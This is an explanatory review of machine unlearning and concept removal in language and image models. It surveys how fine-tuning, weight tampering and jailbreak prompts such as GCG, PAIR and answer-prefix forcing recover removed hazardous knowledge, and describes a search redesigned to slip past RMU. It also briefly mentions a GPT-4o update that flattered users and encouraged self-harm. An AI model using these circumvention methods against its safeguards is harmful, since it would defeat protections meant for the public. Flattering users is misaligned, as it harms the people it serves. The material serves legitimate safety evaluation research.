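# Does Removing a Concept from a Generative Model Make It Harder to Attack?

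## What is removed and what robustness means

Generative models learn to produce text, images or biological sequences by training on large collections of examples. They also learn abilities their developers don't want them to have, such as explaining how to enhance a pathogen, drawing sexual images or imitating a living painter. Removing a concept means changing the model or its training data so that such an ability disappears. Developers do this partly because of privacy and copyright law, and partly for security, in the hope that an attacker cannot extract what the model does not contain.

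Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with a method for making a model fail it. They applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and released the altered model publicly. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) independently tested that model in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It answered 29.9% of the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) correctly, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for blind guessing. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, it scored only one point lower than the original. After they trained it on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge, its biology score rose to 61.6%. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the altered model before this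 training.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Zephyr has about seven billion of them. A model's activations are the intermediate results it computes, layer by layer, as it turns an input into an output, and they change with each input. Pretraining is the first stage of training, which adjusts a language model's weights to predict trillions of words and word fragments ("tokens"). The model acquires most of its knowledge in this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples. It adjusts the weights in the same way but takes a tiny fraction of the computation, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

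### What counts as a feature

Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they write about removing "features", "concepts" or "knowledge". The narrowest target is a single fact, but even that is hard to separate from related facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that if a model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

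A topic is broader. Li and colleagues wanted to remove expert virology and keep ordinary biology, and they had to decide where to separate the two. Their method removed more than they intended, including much of the model's introductory virology.

In image generators the target is usually a visual concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased Van Gogh's style, nudity and cars from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. They noted that a model learns these concepts from a large and unknown part of its training data, so nobody can list the examples to delete. How far the erasure should reach depends on the concept. For a painter's style, they changed the parts of the network that respond to the prompt, so that the style disappeared when a prompt named the painter. For nudity, they changed other parts, because nudity can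 appear in images whose prompts never mention it.

A capability is even harder to define. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. It would be easy to make the model fail the questions in that dataset, but the skill it learned from them might carry over to thousands of other problems, and a test on the original questions would not reveal this.

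"Feature" is also a technical term for a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many activations that tends to appear with one kind of content. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes work that used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations down into such components. The researchers looked for components that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on harmless biology text, and forced them to a negative value whenever they switched on. The goal is still to remove the topic, and whether suppressing a direction does so has to be tested by experiment. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that knowledge in a language model is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, rather than stored in separate units.

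### Four ways to remove one

The commonest route is unlearning by further training. The developer assembles a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as good as before. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and each loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model gets worse at predicting the text in that set. The minus sign turns ordinary training upside down for the forget set, so each step makes the model worse there while holding its loss down on the retain set. The constant $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. Push too hard and the model degrades everywhere, since the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. A popular variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), tempers the push by comparing the model with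 its original self. Shankar and colleagues describe a weakness that NPO does not cure. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever a forbidden answer loses goes to other answers, and some of it goes to paraphrases of the same content.

RMU, the method Li and colleagues used on Zephyr, acts on activations instead of on the model's predictions. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

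where $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the start, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On hazardous text the model's activations move towards a large, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot use, and on ordinary text they stay where they were. Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, has no fixed destination. It trains the activations on harmful text until they stand at right angles to what they were in the original model, and a second term protects the activations on harmless text. Its usual target is harmful output of many kinds, where RMU's is a body of knowledge.

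Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that scrambling activations has much the same effect as raising the loss. Adding small random noise to an activation raises the expected loss by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves around that point. The derivation assumes that the noise is small, but RMU deliberately displaces activations by a large amount, so the argument is better evidence that the two methods are similar than that they are equivalent.

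Weight editing, the second route, changes a particular association directly. An editor finds the neurons or layers that matter most for a fact and alters them so that the model gives a different answer. This usually replaces the fact rather than removing it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss proposals to plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures in this way. They note that edits often fail to carry over to related questions, disturb neighbouring beliefs, and do not scale well.

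A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and suppress a direction in the activations each time the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, which is close to guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. But anyone who has the weights can skip this step and run the original model.

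The fourth route is to leave the data out before pretraining. Stability AI left explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues report that training the model took 150,000 GPU-hours. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers also kept the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (including animals, plants and fungi) out of the data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and a large set of viral proteins out of the data for ESM3-open, a protein model.

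Outsiders can't always tell which route a developer took. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 also found that they could no longer call up particular artists' styles by name, and many assumed that the company had deleted the artists' work. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that the company had removed explicit images from the data but not the artists' work, and that the artists' names had stopped working because the new version encoded prompts differently (Fortune, 2022). The routes can also work together. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and also runs the upside-down training step at intervals during pretraining, which made medical knowledge harder to put back than filtering alone did.

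### Removal and refusal

Most chat models already decline dangerous requests. Refusal training minimises $-\log p_\theta(r \mid q)$, where $r$ is a refusal paired with the question $q$, as *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets out. This makes the refusal likely, but the formula has no term for the answer the model would otherwise have given, so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal, can still bring that answer out. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as the remedy, arguing that a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have.

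Łucki and colleagues tested that difference by training a second copy of Zephyr to refuse the same hazardous questions. They scored each model on the option it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide an answer. After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, the refusing model scored 57.0% on WMDP-Bio, the RMU model 61.6%, and a model unlearned with NPO 52.7%. RMU therefore resisted this attack no better than refusal training, and NPO only slightly better, although answers were easier to decode from the middle layers of the refusing model.

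So a low score is weak evidence that knowledge is absent, and it can even suggest that the knowledge is still there. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) observes that a model which always ranks the correct option last has not forgotten it, because it must still identify the answer to avoid it. A stricter standard is the retrained control, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match such a model, and would call the rest suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. Most of the safety literature uses the word more loosely, for any training that makes chosen content stop appearing. The stricter usage is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge, since there is often no exact list of documents to leave out. But it makes clear what a claim of removal would have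 to establish, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the gradient-based methods they review meets that standard.

### Three claims about robustness

People who say that removal makes a model robust may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that no prompt can bring the removed content back, that further training can't bring it back, or that the model has become harder to attack in general, including on matters unrelated to the removal.

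Li and colleagues mainly defended the claim that unlearning makes a model resist adversarial prompts. They tested only two questions, using an automated search for such prompts. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after more than seven hours of searching, while the same search broke the original model in under 50 steps. They had in mind models that stay on a company's servers, and they knew that fine-tuning could undo the method. Gandikota and colleagues made a much stronger claim, writing that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. Zephyr shows why a model that resists prompts does not necessarily resist further training.

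Resistance to relearning is only a matter of degree, because a model that can still learn can learn the missing material if given enough of it. Mostaque told critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that users could fine-tune it on explicit images, The Decoder reported. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) therefore define resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs before the model crosses a chosen threshold of harm. A defence succeeds if the attacker needs more steps than they are able to run.

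Neither of the other two kinds of robustness implies wider robustness. If a developer removed virology perfectly, the model could still write malware. A jailbreak that got malware out of it before would probably still work, because the retain term keeps everything outside the forget set, including the model's weaknesses, as close as possible to how it was. Zou and colleagues report that circuit breaking does block many attacks that played no part in its training, but the examples it trains on cover many kinds of harm, and they say that the method depends on covering the outputs one wants to prevent.

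Removal can also make a model more fragile. Dang and colleagues found that unlearned language models fail on harmless questions that happen to contain a word from the forget set. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, because unlearning ties the words of the forget set to scrambled activations, even when those words appear in harmless questions. These failures involve no attacker, so they do not measure how well the model withstands attacks on other content. They do count against assuming that removal leaves the rest of the model no more fragile than before.

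### What the attacker can reach

For removed content, what attackers can change about a system matters more than how much they know about it, though security researchers often classify them by knowledge. Someone who reaches the model only through a chatbot or an API can change nothing but the input. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and replace the model quickly, so removal is one of several defenses. No change to the weights can fully protect against a user who pastes the missing information into the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite a language model with no knowledge of biological threats that still answered questions about them when given a relevant text.

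A fine-tuning service gives an outsider more access. Customers upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of its model on them and runs it on its own machines. Rosati and colleagues count such services among the ways harmful fine-tuning can reach closed models. The company still has its filters and can inspect the uploaded data, although detecting deliberately disguised data is an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues suggest that it also run unlearning after the customer's training and before the model goes into service.

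An attacker who has a model's full weights can act after the developer has put all its defenses in place. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off the filters that came with it, read and alter its activations, and fine-tune it unmonitored as often as they like. They can repeat a failed attack with different settings until one works, then share the result. The developer also cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when their paper was written.

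In tests by outside researchers, the best safeguards added after pretraining reportedly lasted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Some models trained on filtered data last for thousands. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes of computing and cost only tens of dollars, and it is unclear how hard it would be to find the right data to train on.

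## How resistance to attack is measured

Suppose a model fails a biology test after unlearning but passes after an attacker fine-tunes it. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, in which case the unlearning failed. Or the model may have relearned it from the attacker's data, which would show only that the model can still learn.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr on ten unrelated examples that contained no virology, so the examples could not have taught the model the answers. But such a small attack can fail to recover knowledge the model still has. Fine-tuning for longer on relevant text is a stronger attack, but it is also more likely to teach the model the answers. Counting the fine-tuning steps an attacker needs doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need if it had truly lost the knowledge.

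### Remembered or taught again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to run a long attack without teaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A model has lost the answer only if its weights would look the same whichever year were correct, apart from the randomness of training. Formally,

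$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning process, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it with an attack.

The developer picks a set of facts the model knows, none of which helps in guessing another, splits them at random into two groups, T and V, and applies unlearning to both. The attacker gets the weights and the facts in T, fine-tunes the model on T, and tests it on V. Since T contains no hints about V, correct answers on V must come from what was already in the weights. Training on T can recover the facts in V because the developer suppressed both groups in the same way, so whatever undoes the suppression for T tends to undo it for V.

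Deeb and Roger built four datasets, and in each they trained on 628 questions (T) and tested on 157 others (V). The Years dataset pairs twentieth-century events with their dates. Their version of MMLU groups the exam's subjects into categories that overlap little, so that T and V come from different fields. For WMDP-Deduped, they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill from WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, which left 785. Random Birthdays consists of invented names and birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. It is the only dataset whose facts are independent by construction. As a check, they ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and the model reached at most 31.2% on V, where guessing gives 25%.

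They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta: the upside-down training described earlier, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. They also required each unlearned model to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on the facts it was meant to retain. On all three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, and for all three methods, the attacked models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When they turned up RMU on *Years* until accuracy on the retained facts fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the dates.

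The results on Random Birthdays were different. RMU failed again, but with the other two methods the attacked model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy, roughly what a model that had never seen the birthdays would score. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Such tests can also be fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, some names in the dataset appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack did recover the information. The result reversed after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates.

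The test can prove that knowledge survived, but not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing the suppression for T might not restore V. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid facts in a model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. This result is reassuring, though the setup is contrived. The test also does not extend to skills such as programming, because practice on some problems always helps with others.

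It is harder than it looks to make the training questions independent of the test questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a small model released before the creation of TOFU, a popular unlearning dataset about invented authors, so the model could not have contained any information about them. Training it on a few hundred of the questions still substantially raised its accuracy on others that should have been unrelated. In an unlearning study, this would have looked like recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger ruled out such leakage for the birthdays, but they could not do the same for their other datasets, because every large language model has been trained on text about the twentieth century. Still, leakage is unlikely to explain most of the 88%. On MMLU, training on some fields would have had to teach the model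 facts from others.

### What counts as recovered

Later studies have adopted this test but report its results in different ways. Write $A_0$ for accuracy before unlearning, $A_u$ for accuracy after it, and $A_a$ for accuracy after the attack. Two common measures of recovery are

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{A_a - A_u}{A_0 - A_u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{A_a}{A_0}.$$

If a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 62% after the attack, it has regained 32 of the 40 points it lost, so $R_{\text{gap}}$ is 80%. Its accuracy is 62/70 of the original, so $R_{\text{ratio}}$ is 89%. The 88% that Deeb and Roger report is a ratio of this kind, except that they also attack the original model and divide by its accuracy after the attack, which cancels out any benefit from practising the question format.

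The ratio is easy to misread because it can be above zero even when an attack achieves nothing. In the example, it would be 43%. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses a third measure, the difference $A_a - A_u$, which is 32 points here.

The choice can change which method looks best. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reused Deeb and Roger's split and datasets to test RMU and MLP Breaking, a method that resembles circuit breaking. They combined both methods with CIR and MCU, which steer unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most. The original model scored 64.0% on their biology questions. The last two columns are calculated from their published accuracies using the formulas above.

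| Method | After unlearning | After attack | Points regained | $R_{\text{gap}}$ | $R_{\text{ratio}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 23.1 | 62% | 78% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 7.3 | 23% | 62% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 7.6 | 18% | 46% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 | 9% | 41% |

For anyone worried about misuse, accuracy after the attack, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing, is more informative than any of the three measures. A model treated with RMU + CIR + MCU regains slightly fewer points than one treated with MLP Breaking + CIR. But RMU + CIR + MCU removed less, so there was less to regain, and its model's accuracy after the attack is almost ten points higher. With MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU, accuracy after the attack is close to that of guessing, yet the ratio is still 41%.

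### Using tampering to anticipate prompts

A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to worry about fine-tuning, but it needs to know whether an untried prompt will bring out the removed knowledge. Its testers can only try the prompts they think of. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether attacks on a model's internals could help assess that risk in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

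One study used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tested 65 models: eight versions from each method, saved at intervals during unlearning, and one model that other researchers had released. Every model was attacked in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: one altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, one altered later activations, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text. Each attack had to work for any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

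Che and colleagues rate each method by how far it lowers WMDP-Bio accuracy, minus any loss of general ability, as a share of the largest drop possible. Before any attack, circuit breaking had the best rating, 0.96 out of 1. The strongest of the five prompt attacks raised the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 26% to 28%, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

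The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. They regained more than 30 percentage points against every method that left the model working well. Against six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples regained more than 25 points. As with Zephyr, that is too little training to teach a model much virology. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, mostly resisted them, and the TAR models had trouble producing fluent text.

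On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two hostile fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts too, but the results for circuit breaking show that the reverse does not follow.

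Fine-tuning therefore gives an upper estimate of what prompts can do, often far too high. The success of milder tampering, especially deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could also include tampering. The gain is modest, and the 65 models are not fully independent cases, because all are versions of one base model and many were saved from the same training run.

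### Choices that change the verdict

A control model, retrained without the removed concept, shows how much an attack can achieve when there is nothing to recover. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes such a check for image classifiers, in which researchers trained a separate model without each of ten classes. These models had 0% accuracy on the missing class, but an earlier relearning attack raised it to between 39% and 86%. An equally large rise in an unlearned model would therefore not be evidence that it had retained anything about the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the unlearned and retrained models on activations as well as outputs, because traces of the removed data can remain inside a model even when its outputs look right.

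Language models trained from scratch without the concept, as controls, are expensive, so most unlearning studies have to do without them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, with and without text on dangerous biology, under a $476,000 computing contract.

The effort testers put into the attack matters as much, because an attack can fail due to poorly chosen settings as well as a strong safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack. It kept the most harmful result, as scored by StrongREJECT, which rates responses to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its response is. Every model, including five with added defences, could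 be pushed above 0.74.

Measured resistance depends on the strength of the attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on mostly harmless data, careful tuning of the Booster defence lowered the post-attack score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence in that comparison lowered any model's score below 0.82.

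The number of steps is a poor basis for comparing attacks across studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest attacks in ten earlier papers ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step attack, by Łucki and colleagues, used one example per step. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with 16 examples in each, which is about three times as many steps but more than fifty times as many examples. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) suggests plotting an attack's success against the computation it uses. The proposal is for jailbreaks, which can differ by orders of magnitude in computation even when they make the same number of queries.

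Testers also have to limit how much general ability an attack may destroy. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged complies with dangerous requests but would probably give little useful help.

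The same applies to defences, because a model that can barely answer anything will also fail questions about viruses. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B did somewhat better than the undefended model in its worst case, but before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. RMU's figures in the table above have a similar problem, because RMU had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

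TamperBench mainly measures refusal. Hossain and colleagues say they did not study defences that work by keeping knowledge out of a model. StrongREJECT rewards an answer for being specific and convincing, so a model can score well while getting the virology wrong. The TamperBench results are strong evidence that refusals do not survive tampering. The benchmark's main contribution to the study of removed knowledge is its procedure of searching widely, keeping the worst case, and rejecting attacks that wreck the model.

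A test before and after an attack also hides the course of the attack. A safeguard that collapses at step 50 looks the same at the end as one that lasts until step 400, as Dahlgren and Muhamed point out in *TamperTest* (2026). They measure the model throughout the attack and combine the results in a tamper resistance integral,

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

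where $t$ is the training step and $T$ the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the formula multiplies them at each step, a model gets little credit for being safe at one moment and capable at another. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

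Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked each model for 500 steps and tested it every 100. That interval is too long to assess most unlearning methods, which Che and colleagues undid within 16 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking of eleven models is also hard to interpret, because a model can score well by having high general ability or by knowing little virology to begin with, as well as by resisting the attack. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added defence, came first with a score of 0.358.

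TAR ranked last with a score of 0.145, although its average safety was 0.917. This safety score means it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, which the formula counts as safety. A better formula would give no credit for accuracy below 25%. Small differences between the other models are unreliable because each test had only 100 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

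### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of the figures for removed knowledge come from multiple-choice tests, and one of these, WMDP-Bio, is easy to score well on without the knowledge it tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three large language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

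O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, leaving 868 that are harder to answer by elimination. Some of the 405 may have tested real knowledge, because an expert can sometimes tell from the options alone which statement is true. The team also made a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together. Testers instead measure the probability the model gives each answer separately, then compare the results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full test, 65% on the reduced one and 46% on the version without visible options. Part of the last drop comes from the harder format.

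This matters for recovery because an attack can teach a model test-taking shortcuts. Suppose that unlearning lowers a model's score from 70% to 26%, about the figures for circuit breaking in Che and colleagues' study, and that an attack then teaches it only to prefer long answers. Its score could rise to 46%, and the gap formula would give a recovery of 45% even though the model had regained no knowledge of biology. The 66% that Che and colleagues reached is well above anything these shortcuts have produced alone. The 49.8% for RMU in the table above is not well above that level, although it comes from a smaller set of questions on which the shortcuts may work less well.

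Prompt attacks have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that places an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when they scored the letter the model rated most probable, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. They also calculated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers the attack got right, which would take roughly 1,430 bits, though this doesn't show that the string contains those answers.

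In a further experiment, researchers trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test itself, optimised a string on that copy, and then used the string on the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though it had not undergone unlearning and so had no hidden knowledge for the string to uncover. The string may have passed on answers from the copy, or it may have pushed the model towards the kind of guessing that lets models score 50% to 55% without seeing the questions.

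The answer format can even reverse the comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues measured how often a short optimised string could make a model write out the correct answer. RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity questions, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. The researchers recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add and report results for written answers as well as multiple-choice letters.

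## Unlearned language models under adversarial prompts

Jailbreak prompts vary much more than the harmful answers they are written to elicit. A request for bomb-making instructions can be wrapped in a story, a string of nonsense or an appeal to research, but the instructions themselves are much the same. In 2024 two research groups built defences on this observation by making models unlearn the harmful answers instead of teaching them to recognise hostile requests.

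### Unlearning harmful answers

In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-2-chat-7B, a Meta chat model that already refused most dangerous requests. They used an uncensored model to answer the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. They then trained Llama to make those answers less likely, surrounding each request with random text to imitate a jailbreak. Two other terms in the loss preserved the model's refusals and its knowledge of the things the answers mentioned. Without the second term, a model that had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the everyday uses of a common chemical.

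The strongest of the four attacks used another language model to rewrite each request persuasively. It succeeded on 67.3% of requests against the original model and 8.8% after unlearning. The success rate of GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes it comply, fell from 40.6% to 8.3%. The average score on seven general benchmarks barely changed. On 417 reworded requests, the persuasion attack's success rate fell from 77.0% to 8.2%. Those requests covered the same topics as the training data, so this shows only that the defence did not depend on the exact wording.

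A control experiment in the same paper is a reason for caution about all such figures, because it shows that a defence can look good by making the model worse at following any instruction. Lu and colleagues unlearned strings of random tokens, which had no harmful content, without the training terms that protect the model. The success rate of one well-known jailbreak still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, and the model's general score dropped by about two points. When they restored the protective terms, unlearning random strings left the success rate at 19.0%, while unlearning harmful answers reduced it to 0.6%, so forgetting the harmful text did contribute.

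Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, asked whether the effect reaches subjects that the training never touched. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO with a term that teaches refusals and a term that protects ordinary conversation. They split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, into two halves with no request in common, and trained on one half without showing the model a single jailbreak. These are the attack success rates on the other half, in per cent, for two open chat models:

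| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: no defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning | Mistral-7B: no defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25 | 17 | 0 | 67 | 34 | 1 |
| Ten handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0.8 | 74.2 | 27.3 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN (evolving prompts) | 91 | 78 | 1 | 94 | 77 | 4 |
| GCG | 73 | 68 | 4 | 87 | 84 | 5 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 80 | 69 | 15 | 73 | 65 | 26 |
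| Forcing the answer's first words | 87 | 88 | 0 | 92 | 85 | 0 |

The undefended models had been fine-tuned on harmless dialogues, which can itself weaken refusals, so the starting rates may be somewhat high. The gap is still very large, and it is the best evidence that removing some harmful content makes a model harder to attack on other harmful content.

Zhang and colleagues call this spread to new subjects implicit unlearning, but it is weaker evidence that the model lost any knowledge. A hundred answers about theft, fraud and similar subjects contain few of the facts needed to build a bomb, so unlearning them is very unlikely to have deleted those facts. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's activations on harmful answers cluster together, apart from those on harmless ones, and that harmful answers share steps and stock phrases. After unlearning, even an opening such as "Here's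 a plan" became improbable when the plan was harmful. The models still gave useful answers to at least 97% of 100 harmless questions about closely related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works. Unlearning seems instead to have suppressed harmful-sounding answers in general, which may be just as good for defending against jailbreaks.

The suppression also made Llama refuse 29.6% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, up from 4.0%. With circuit breaking, which gave about the same protection, Llama refused only 5.2% of them. The attacks that still got past the suppression mostly asked for things with no set procedure, such as a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity. In a further test on 16 categories of risk, the defence also did poorly on bias and hate, where the harm does not depend on any particular piece of knowledge.

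Later work has mostly confirmed the low success rates. *JPU* (2026) retested Safe Unlearning for comparison with a new defence and reports attack success rates against Safe Unlearning from under 1% to about 16%. This counts as a fair replication because researchers proposing a competing method have no reason to favour the older one. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) located the parts of a network most responsible for harmful output and neutralised them in Vicuna, LLaMA and GPT-J. They report large drops in attack success and better resistance to unfamiliar attacks than refusal training. They also call the forgetting irreversible, but jailbreak benchmarks cannot establish this because a jailbreak does not change the model's weights.

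### An attack built for the defence

Łucki and colleagues studied hazardous knowledge instead of harmful behaviour, and they set a harder test. They counted unlearning as a failure if any method could recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data almost unrelated to the removed knowledge. They gave the attacker the unlearned model's weights and the original model, or a close substitute for the original made by fine-tuning the protection away. They chose such a strong attacker because they wanted to know what remained in the weights, and because developers increasingly publish them.

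For their comparison with ordinary safety training, Łucki and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a copy of Zephyr to refuse. Unlike plain refusal training, DPO also penalises the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues, who count DPO as a form of unlearning, found that with a strong enough setting it blocks jailbreaks about as well as Safe Unlearning. Their finding that unlearning beats plain refusal training is therefore consistent with Łucki and colleagues' finding that unlearning has little advantage over safety training that already makes the correct answer less likely.

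Earlier researchers had reported that GCG did not work on RMU. It failed because the gradients it follows pass through the activations that RMU has scrambled, which misleads the search. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no working string exists. Łucki and colleagues redesigned the search to find text that, placed before the question, would keep the model from detecting the topic, so that the scrambling never started. In terms of Dang and colleagues' backdoor comparison, the adapted attack stops the trigger from firing.

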